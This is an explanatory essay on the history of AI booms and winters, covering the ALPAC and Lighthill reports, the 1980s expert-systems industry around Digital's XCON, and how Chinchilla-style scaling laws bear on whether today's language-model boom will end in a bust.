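# Whether predictable scaling and broad usage break AI's historical boom-bust pattern

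## What is AI's boom-and-bust pattern, and what would count as breaking it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, translating a text or holding a conversation. The field took its name from a 1956 research workshop at Dartmouth College. Since then, funding and enthusiasm have repeatedly risen and fallen. Researchers made large promises, governments and later companies paid for the work, results fell short, and much of the money went elsewhere. People in the field use the term "AI winter" for the years after a boom when funding, commercial interest and the standing of AI research fall sharply.

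A new AI boom is under way, and some of its supporters believe it will not end the way earlier booms did. Their case depends partly on what ended those booms and partly on what they mean by an end.

### From the first promises to the cuts of the 1970s

Early predictions about AI were specific and included dates. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in a Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or demands for particular results.

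Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its backing. In 1954 a demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University turned a few chosen Russian sentences into good English, and American agencies funded translation projects for the next decade, then asked for a review. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It cited a test on physics texts in which readers of raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension. Human editors could correct the output, but paying them cancelled the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for contract translators, who were in surplus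 anyway. The committee also printed recent samples beside the 1954 sentences, which read better because the demonstrators had picked the text.

Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, and people learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. The collapse was more gradual than it is usually described. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, while work at the University of Texas went on until 1975, and Hutchins (2014) adds that research continued in Canada, France and Germany. The committee put ten years of spending at about $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer to the truth. The committee also wanted some work on computers and language to continue. Its chairman proposed $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the scientific study of language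 by computer, which is more than the average of $2 million a year implied by the committee's estimate.

Neural networks lost ground soon afterwards. The simplest of them, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices cannot do. The standard textbook example is outputting "yes" when one of two inputs is on, but not both. To output "yes" for either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold. To output "no" when both inputs are off, the threshold must be zero or more. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. Networks with more layers can do this task, but researchers had no widely known way to train them. It is hard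 to say how much of the later neglect of neural networks the book caused, but a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed the whole approach in two sentences, as Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM.

In Britain, the setback came from an outsider's review. The Science Research Council, which funded academic research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for a personal view of AI, which he gave after two months of reading and correspondence. The Council published his survey with replies from specialists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973)). Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted of building robots and general problem-solvers. He found the work in automation and brain modelling respectable if disappointing, but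 he was scathing about the bridge.

Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. Lighthill wrote that in theorem-proving programs, this growth rapidly cancelled the benefit of more computer power. General methods had disappointed their inventors, and the programs that did work, such as DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, relied on a great deal of human knowledge about one subject.

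A note accompanying Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Legislators were worried about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War. The law hurt AI laboratories that had relied on ARPA's easy funding terms, though it was not a judgement on AI itself.

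### One winter or two?

Many popular histories call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. During and before those years, the field lost most American support for machine translation, much of the British establishment's goodwill, and the open-ended contracts of a few famous laboratories. Haigh disputes that these losses amounted to a winter for the field as a whole.

To track ordinary researchers, Haigh used the membership rolls of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so AI was growing faster than computing as a whole. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English-language books also rose through the decade. Haigh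 says that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the Lighthill report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh, and he finds it unclear how, or whether, the report led to cuts abroad.

The membership figures are good evidence about interest but weak evidence about funding, because joining a society costs little and a count of members cannot show what happened to research budgets. Haigh presents the figures as a first step and allows that the most visible laboratories may have suffered. The field also lost prestige. After Simon and his colleague Allen Newell won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, no AI researcher won it again for 19 years. Commercial interest could hardly collapse, since there had been so little of it. On the definition used here, the 1970s look like a period of severe local cuts and some loss of standing,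 and the case for a general winter is weak. This matters for arguments from history, because AI may have had only one general winter rather than two.

Nobody seriously disputes the later boom-bust cycle. Funding returned in the early 1980s, drawn by expert systems (programs that apply hand-written if-then rules from human specialists to one narrow task) and by fear of Japan, whose government had announced an ambitious Fifth Generation computer project. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. The planners assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

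At the field's annual American conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which DARPA's vehicles failed, start-ups folded, companies lost interest and researchers renamed their projects to get funding. He called it unlikely. Haigh writes that most of this had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money to numerical supercomputing. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. By 2010, books in English mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no Turing Award from 1995 to 2010 was given for work in AI. Haigh calls this a two-decade slump but cautions that his evidence is mostly American and British. In South Korea, funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

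One clear case and one disputed case are not much to generalise from, so people often appeal to a supposed law of technology instead. The best-known is the hype cycle of the consultancy Gartner. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* describes how a technology climbs from a trigger to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and then might reach a "Plateau of Productivity". The Economist has estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the whole cycle. That figure is rough, and it depends on which technologies one counts and what one accepts as a trough. But if it is anywhere near right, investors cannot infer from the curve that a slump must come or that a recovery will follow one. An argument that AI will repeat its past therefore has to rest on the causes of AI's own busts.

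### Three outcomes under one word

"Bust" can mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel over the present boom comes from sliding between them.

- A **financial bust** is a sharp, lasting fall in share prices and investment in an industry, whether or not its technology keeps improving.
- An **AI winter** is the wider retreat described above, which takes in research funding, commercial interest and scientific standing, and lasts for years.
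- A **capability stall** is a period in which the best AI systems stop improving, or improve much more slowly than before.

A financial bust is hard to recognise at the time because it is defined as lasting, and a fall of a few weeks may be either the start of one or a dip. The dot-com crash began on 10 March 2000, but a week later the New York Times was reporting that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had bounced back (New Statesman, 2024). By October 2002 technology shares had lost almost 80 per cent of their peak value.

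In the AI winter that began in the late 1980s, the field's funding and reputation sank for years, but there was no general stall in capability. DARPA's speech-recognition work progressed well in the same period, and research the agency had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles. Neural-network research, which revived in the 1980s, continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", partly because "AI" had come to mean programs built on explicit rules. In the 2010s that work returned to the centre of the field as deep learning. Progress was uneven, and several of the projects that had first attracted the money did disappoint. A boom can end because one favoured approach stalls, even while a neglected one is improving.

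### The argument that this time differs

Stated as premises, the case for a break with the past runs as follows.

1. Capability rises predictably with compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.
2. The systems are general: one model can handle many kinds of task.
3. Usage and revenue are measured, and they are large.
4. The gains do not depend on any single application.

Therefore, the argument concludes, past booms are a poor guide to this one.

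Each premise is a claim that AI has overcome an earlier weakness. Lighthill found that extra computing power improved results very little. Supporters of the present boom point to scaling laws, fitted formulas that estimate a model's prediction error from its size, training data and compute. The planners of Strategic Computing also had faith in better hardware, but they had no measured relation between hardware and results. Lighthill also found that programs worked only when their makers packed them with knowledge of one subject, and the premise about generality is that this is no longer true. The premise about usage concerns what Haigh thinks was perhaps the most important weakness. For its first few decades, AI produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that success was near.

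A general system can still depend on a single application, because independence is a matter of where the benefits and income come from. A model that can do a thousand things may earn most of its money from one of them. It would then be exposed much as machine translation was in 1966, when the need reviewers examined was for translations of Russian documents for American agencies.

The conclusion also needs to be split into a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that there will be no bust of any kind. The weak form is that there will be no AI winter and no capability stall, though share prices may fall, perhaps a long way. Some defenders of the boom argue for the weak form, but people hear them as promising the strong one.

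None of the four premises establishes the strong form. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a company whose revenue doubles can still lose half its value if investors had expected revenue to triple. Ruling out a financial bust requires a further premise, that investors have not already paid for more growth than will occur. Facts about the technology cannot establish that premise, because it is about prices.

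The weak form requires less, but the premise about compute can also be used against it. If capability rises because developers use more compute, then further progress depends on someone continuing to pay for that compute. A deep enough financial bust could shrink training budgets and so slow progress. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much improvement researchers could still get from better methods on the machines they already had. Anyone who defends the weak conclusion therefore has to explain why a fall in share prices would not also slow progress in AI.

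### Which differences matter

Every boom differs from the last in many ways, but most of the differences don't affect whether it ends badly. The test from here on is whether a difference removes a cause of past busts, such as those described above.

| What helped to end earlier funding | Who describes it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power bought little extra ability | Lighthill and colleagues | Ability that keeps rising as compute rises |
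| Programs worked only on subjects their makers had built into them | Lighthill and colleagues | Systems that take on new tasks without a rebuild |
| The machine's work, once corrected, cost more than a person's | ALPAC | Customers who keep paying a price that covers the full cost |
| A few sponsors carried the field | Communications of the ACM | Many independent payers, none of them able to end the boom alone |
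| Laws and budgets changed for reasons unrelated to AI | Communications of the ACM, Communications of the ACM | Income that does not hang on one government's decisions |

Neither faster computers nor wider interest is enough to show that the pattern has broken. Computers became much faster between 1973 and 1987, but the winter still came; speed matters only if it produces abilities that people want. SIGART's membership nearly tripled while military funding for the leading laboratories came with more conditions, so growing interest did not protect the field's main source of money. For the same reason, a large number of users today is weak evidence that AI will avoid another bust until one knows what they pay and what it costs to serve them.

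Passing the test for one cause of past busts does not rule out the others. If scaling laws held perfectly and every new model improved by the expected amount, that would answer Lighthill's complaint about computing power but would not protect a boom that relied on a handful of funders. The test is also based on earlier booms, so it cannot detect a cause that they did not have. Government agencies paid for most of the AI research of the 1960s, and when they lost patience, the laboratories lost grants but had no lenders to repay. When companies borrow to build, a disappointment that once would have closed a research project can force a sale of assets, and investors who never thought about AI may find that they own some of the debt.

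## How much real progress and revenue did the expert-systems boom have?

The expert systems of the 1980s boom worked, some of them for years, and large companies paid for them. The problem was that success with one customer did little to make the next one cheaper to serve. This history weakens the argument that the present boom is safe because its products work and its customers are real.

### What R1 did at Digital

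Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, let customers choose their machines part by part, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. Technical editors had to catch these mistakes and draw up assembly instructions, and their work had become a bottleneck. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed.

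In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a prototype of a different kind of program. The prototype became R1, which Digital renamed XCON. Given a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, R1 added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together.

R1 had a store of if-then rules, a working memory that held the order and the half-finished design, and an interpreter, or inference engine, that chose which rule to apply, as John McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* (1981). One rule was, roughly, that if R1 was fitting circuit boards into slots, the next board was one that connects terminals, and enough slots of the right type were free, it should check whether there was panel space for the board. On each cycle the inference engine compared every rule with the working memory and applied one whose conditions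 were met. This changed the working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. When several rules matched at once, R1 favoured the more specific one. Because all the knowledge about computers was in the rules and the component data, a company could in principle build a new expert system by keeping the inference engine and writing rules about another subject.

The method avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained of, at least for this task. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step, so the number of possible sequences is 478 digits long. R1 hardly searched, because its rules held enough knowledge about VAX computers to pick the right part each time without undoing earlier choices. This was real technical progress, but Lighthill's other complaint, about built-in knowledge, still applied.

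In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so R1 got at least 38 orders right. All but two were in details finer than human editors normally worked out. Digital began using the program in January 1980, and people there expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon. But from May to December, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders.

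This disturbed many people at Digital, but R1 had probably not got worse. McDermott divides the problems fairly evenly into wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and false alarms. If each report concerned one problem, the rules or the component data were at fault in about 24 per cent of orders, much the same rate as in the test. Accuracy later rose, reaching 95–98 per cent by 1986 according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

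The improvement took a lot of labour. R1 needed about twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task, and its users kept asking for more. In July 1980 one plant manager complained that R1 completed every incomplete order, although the plant wanted to assemble the parts it had while someone rang the customer. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, so the developers had to add a second pass. *R1 And Beyond*, a mid-1980s account by the Digital researcher Polit, describes how the program kept growing after Digital took it over.

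| Date | Rules in R1/XCON | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | A prototype that could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Rules for special situations |
| June 1980 | about 500 | A rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Incomplete orders, special customer requirements, floor plans and corrections |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other machines |

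R1 took less than one person-year of work to become good enough to start replacing human experts. Digital then hired 12 people to look after it: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. Most were engineers with no background in AI, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid the same trouble with later systems, Digital set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. The rules were still causing difficulty in 1987. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a later account by members of the company's team, cites one paper called "Taming of R1" and another about coping with "a very large rulebase".

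Popular accounts of XCON tend to lead with the money it saved, but they disagree on the amount. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year, while the blog post *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* gives $40 million. They also disagree about the number of orders. Middlesex gives 80,000 as the total XCON had processed by 1986, while the blog post gives it as the number processed each year. Neither McDermott's article nor Polit's gives a figure for savings. Either savings estimate might be right, but the fact that Digital kept paying people to extend XCON is better evidence of its value.

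XCON's success also owed something to luck. Digital had a bigger configuration problem with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and looser rules for combining them. The developers nearly started with the PDP-11, and McDermott thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. Other companies that wanted a similar system could not assume that their own problems would be as manageable as the one XCON started with.

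### A small industry with large customers

Estimates of commercial investment in AI for 1985 are typically about $1 billion, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert-systems boom with the present one. IBM, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors all built expert systems for their own use.

Sales were much smaller than investment. The fullest figures are in *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based on interviews and press reports. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. Expert-system sales reached about $74 million in 1985. The market for Lisp machines, workstations designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used, was worth about $85 million that year and $200 million in 1986. In 1986 forecasters expected the whole AI market to reach between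 $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990, but Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million.

The leading software companies were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. They mostly sold "shells", which are inference engines without the rules, and helped customers write their own. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, sold the hardware.

| Company | Product | Year | Revenue | Result |
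|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | 1986 | about $116 million (58 per cent of a $200 million market) | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Lisp machines | 1984 | $10 million | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| IntelliCorp | Shell | 1989 | $22 million | Profit of almost $1 million, its last |
| Teknowledge | Shells and consulting | 1988 | $14 million | Loss of $10 million |
| Applied Expert Systems | Financial planning | Late 1980s | $8–9 million, then $2 million | Lost its main client |
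| Palladian | Business planning | About 1987 | about $3 million at most | Closed in 1989 |

Some customers earned high returns from expert systems. Inference built a program for American Express that helped staff decide whether to approve unusual credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips reports an internal rate of return, the yearly return on the money invested, of 45–67 per cent from productivity savings alone. In 1988, Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a book of success stories from other companies. Feigenbaum was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to found both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and a collection of successes cannot show how often companies failed. Phillips found that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use, and many stopped at the prototype.

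Investors paid in advance for a lot of growth. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings, and IntelliCorp's shares traded that year at about 50 times projected earnings. By late 1985 Lisp Machines had raised $40 million, four times its previous year's sales, and had yet to make a profit. Such a company could have satisfied customers and still be unable to survive a slower year.

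### Governments join in

Part of the demand came from governments afraid of falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1981 as a joint effort of government, industry and universities to make AI practical by 1992. Two years later, Feigenbaum and McCorduck published a book that presented the project as a challenge to the rest of the world. Phillips thinks Feigenbaum meant to scare readers into action, and he succeeded. Britain started its Alvey programme in 1983, and American companies set up a research consortium in Texas, partly funded by the Pentagon.

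Japan's project did not meet its goals, and the fear of Japanese superiority proved unfounded. Phillips collects several explanations for the failure, including excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institution in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among the researchers.

According to Phillips, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI, and those firms bought tools. Government money made the market for shells larger than commercial demand alone would have. Chuck Williams, one of Inference's founders, had said in 1983 that selling development tools would not work as a strategy, but for a few years it worked well enough for all four of the leading software companies. Their sales were real, but they overstated what businesses would buy without government support.

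### The warning of 1984

The field's leading researchers could see some of this. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where Drew McDermott set out his worst case, other speakers gave more specific reasons to worry. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains a transcript.

Roger Schank of Yale, who had started a company himself, worried that large corporations such as oil companies and computer makers were all forming AI groups without enough trained people to fill them. Many of the recruits had only read a book about AI. He expected the groups to produce less than their companies hoped, and the companies' presidents to complain to senior people at the Defense Department, where AI would then lose its standing as well. He allowed that the technology might be good and the people able, and that the work might just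 take longer than anyone had planned. Someone from DARPA had also told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, was calmer. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all starting AI programmes, and he thought the people in charge were level-headed. He said government funding was hard to start but likely to continue for a time once it had, though DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle project three years later.

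The panel was right about the danger but gave little indication of when it would arrive. The market for Lisp machines more than doubled between 1985 and 1986, and Lisp Machines Inc. did not file for bankruptcy until April 1987, nearly three years after the conference. Anyone who acted on the warning immediately would have missed the industry's best years, which is a good reason to be cautious about current warnings that give dates.

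### Why the boom ended

The most damaging weakness was the cost of acquiring expert knowledge. A company that bought a shell still had to find experts, get them to explain what they did, and turn the answers into rules. This work made up most of the cost of an expert system, and the shell did little to reduce it. IntelliCorp tried to teach customers to do it, but its own engineers built, or helped closely with, most of the successful systems that used its shell. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge got half its sales from services and only a quarter from software. Custom work brought in 90 per cent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and by 1989 the company had still never made a profit. Investors had paid for software companies, which can make another copy of a program for almost nothing, but these firms relied heavily on consulting, where revenue grows only as fast as a firm can hire.

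Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Senator adds that they lacked common sense, could not learn and coped badly with incomplete information. In 1984 the American researcher Douglas Lenat tried to supply the missing common sense by starting Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. He expected it to take ten years. In 1989 the estimate was five more years, and a decade later it was another ten years until a consumer product. More effort did not bring the project much closer to completion, so the approach itself was limited, and more money would not have fixed that.

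Maintenance added to the cost each year. Digital could afford it because XCON served the whole company, and because Digital was the main supplier of computers to university AI laboratories and so already had close ties to them. A firm with a smaller problem and no such ties had to find the same kind of specialist for a smaller benefit.

Many expert systems automated too little of the job. Medical diagnosis was a popular subject, and Stanford University's MYCIN matched physicians in recommending antibiotics. But diagnosis is a small part of what doctors do, so automating it hardly affected their productivity. Several people at a large firm may handle the same airline reservation over several days, and they most need a shared database. Expert systems had to connect to such databases to be useful, but most were written in Lisp, which few corporate computer departments knew. Lisp programmers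 were scarce and expensive, and a department often had to build the connection itself.

The Lisp machine companies had a separate problem with competition from general workstations, which were worse for AI work but sold in far greater numbers and improved quickly. Symbolics cut the price of its machines from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years and still lost customers to Sun Microsystems, whose workstations cost about half as much. Symbolics had also signed ten-year office leases in 1986, when it expected to keep growing, and was still paying for them when sales fell. Software makers faced the same pressure from cheaper products, which benefited users of expert systems. IntelliCorp's shell cost $60,000 and Teknowledge's cheaper one $12,000, but by 1988 a customer could buy a simple shell for a personal computer for $99.

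DARPA's research money had made up a large part of the AI market, and the agency cut much of it in the late 1980s. Phillips found that the companies with the strongest university connections had won most of the early government contracts, and then had more trouble finding other customers. Inference, an outsider that had struggled to get DARPA work, had to look for private customers earlier, which helped it survive. Relying on private customers was also risky. Applied Expert Systems depended on the insurer Travelers, which used its software to plan clients' finances. When Congress changed the tax laws, Travelers gave up its tax-shelter business, and Applied Expert Systems lost most of its revenue in a day.

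These causes reinforced each other. High costs for each new application kept sales low, low sales left the companies dependent on a few backers, and cheap rivals made it hard to raise prices. It is hard to say which mattered most. Phillips puts much of the blame on managers who came from universities and cared more about technology than about customers. That was surely part of it, but experienced executives who took over later also failed to sell shells at a profit for long.

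The software companies, at least, survived the crash, though Senator notes that none of the leading four exists today. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and another company bought Inference in 1999. Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Most had moved into customer service, business software or consulting long before they were sold or closed. Oracle and other database companies also absorbed the technology by adding rule processing to their products, and people stopped calling it AI.

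### How language models compare

Senator treats large language models as another way to capture knowledge, using enormous amounts of text where expert systems used interviews with specialists. To compare the two booms among researchers, he counted the paper titles at AAAI's conferences that mentioned each technology. Eight titles included "expert" or "expert system" in 1980, and nine did in 1982. Titles that mentioned large language models went from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

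The gap between nine and 264 exaggerates the difference, because the conference is far bigger now. Senator's counts for AAAI's separate meeting on applications give a fairer comparison, since that meeting long accepted only systems already in use. In 1991, eight of its 21 papers had "expert" in the title. In 2025, four of the nine papers on deployed systems mentioned language models. The two booms look rather alike by this measure, although nine papers is a tiny sample. The older counts also reacted slowly to the industry's troubles. The share of "expert" titles was still rising in 1991, several years after those troubles began, and collapsed only in 1992. A growing number of working applications therefore doesn't show that a bust is far away.

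The difference in money is harder to dismiss. Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The two figures may not measure exactly the same things, and a dollar bought more in 1985, but neither point comes close to explaining a 250-fold difference. A larger boom reaches more customers and can do more damage if it fails.

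Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism, or what he calls explosion. The expert-systems boom ended in disillusionment. In realism, enthusiasm cools gradually and the technology becomes an ordinary tool. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but his evidence is an analogy with one earlier boom, which is useful only to the extent that the two booms share causes.

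### Which causes remain

Expert-system shells needed someone to interview an expert and write hundreds of rules for each new subject, and this weakness did the shell companies the most harm. A language model can answer questions on a new subject without that work. A developer can sell the same model to a bank and a hospital, though this doesn't guarantee that it will perform well for either. Language models also avoid the isolation of Lisp, since customers can use them in plain English on the computers they already own. DARPA no longer supports the market, and companies and consumers pay for most of today's use.

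Other causes are still present. People who sell AI still help set expectations for it, and investors still pay in advance for forecast growth. Companies still make long commitments based on those forecasts, as Symbolics did with its offices. Language models have to connect to a firm's databases before they can do much of its routine work, and building that connection still takes skilled labour for each customer. Dependence on a few large clients, which ruined Applied Expert Systems, is a danger for any young company in any industry.

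Whether language models are less brittle than expert systems is disputed. R1 could do nothing outside its narrow subject, whereas a language model will give some answer to almost any question. But when R1 made a mistake, its developers could find the faulty rule and change it. People cannot easily examine the billions of numbers in which a language model stores what it has learned, and Senator warns that some of that knowledge is inaccurate. A language model may therefore be less brittle than R1 in most uses but still unacceptable where mistakes have serious consequences.

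People disagree about maintenance for similar reasons. A developer can improve one model for all its customers at once, which nobody could do with XCON's rules. But a firm's prices, products and procedures still change, and someone has to keep the system's information about them up to date. If that takes little work, language models will have avoided one of the main costs of 1980s expert systems. If each customer needs a permanent team like Digital's, the model itself may be a small part of what the customer spends.

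Hardware could also be evidence for or against another bust. AI again depends on specialised machines. But small companies made Lisp machines mainly for research laboratories, while some of the world's richest corporations make today's AI chips and build them into ordinary computing systems. Nvidia is therefore much less likely than Symbolics to lose its business to cheaper general-purpose computers. The companies that buy its chips, however, can still lose money if better chips arrive before the old ones have earned back their cost.

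The evidence is also mixed on whether current AI systems do enough of anyone's job. Senator cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function, and an MIT project that found 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots failed. Both can be true, since a firm may use a chatbot every day and still abandon a more ambitious project. Pilots can also fail for reasons that later products fix. But Phillips found a similar mix of widespread interest and frequent failure in the 1980s, when American Express earned an excellent return and most other companies' expert systems never got past the prototype.

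## What do scaling laws predict, and how well have they held?

Developers of language models use scaling laws to forecast how much a model's prediction error will fall if they spend more on it, and these forecasts have a good record. No company in the expert-systems boom could work out in advance how much its program would improve if it spent ten times as much. But customers don't pay for low prediction error, and people who argue from scaling laws tend to support them with charts of how fast AI has improved from year to year, which is a different measure.

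### How the formula works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero. At a loss of 1.94, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the true next tokens is about 14 per cent.

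*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) found that error in vision, language and speech fell as a power law with the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) describes this pattern as strikingly consistent, but points out that it gave no way to predict how well a particular model would do. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar relationship between a language model's size and its loss, over many orders of magnitude.

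Researchers at DeepMind then put size and data into one formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They fitted their results to this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many names could follow "My sister is called". A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

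The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the data penalty is 0.163. Adding both penalties to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both parameters and tokens by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

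| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 | 0.036 |

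Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 29 per cent of the loss that remains above the floor. Each gain is therefore smaller than the last, and it costs ten times as much unless computing gets cheaper. Lighthill made a similar complaint about search programs. Since both cases show diminishing returns, the important difference is how much useful ability each step adds.

### Kaplan's advice and its correction

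A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, advising developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. The largest models of the standard design grew from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 530 billion by early 2022, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

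Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model and which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan's group used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and recorded losses along the way. A model partway through a long schedule does worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same data, and this distorted the comparison between size and data. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

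The new advice implied that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its compute. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times as many tokens and about the same compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. This small difference in loss came with a larger difference on MMLU, a test of 57 mostly academic subjects, where Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly and Gopher 60 per cent. A group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

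*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much compute the correction saved. For a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a developer who switched from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's needed 1.75 times less compute to reach the same loss. For a model the size of Google's PaLM, the developer needed four times less. Developers who had followed the 2020 law closely had thus wasted up to three-quarters of some very large compute budgets. Loss had still fallen as compute rose, as the law predicted, but the advice on how to allocate that compute was wrong. A smooth scaling curve can therefore occur even when the training method is inefficient.

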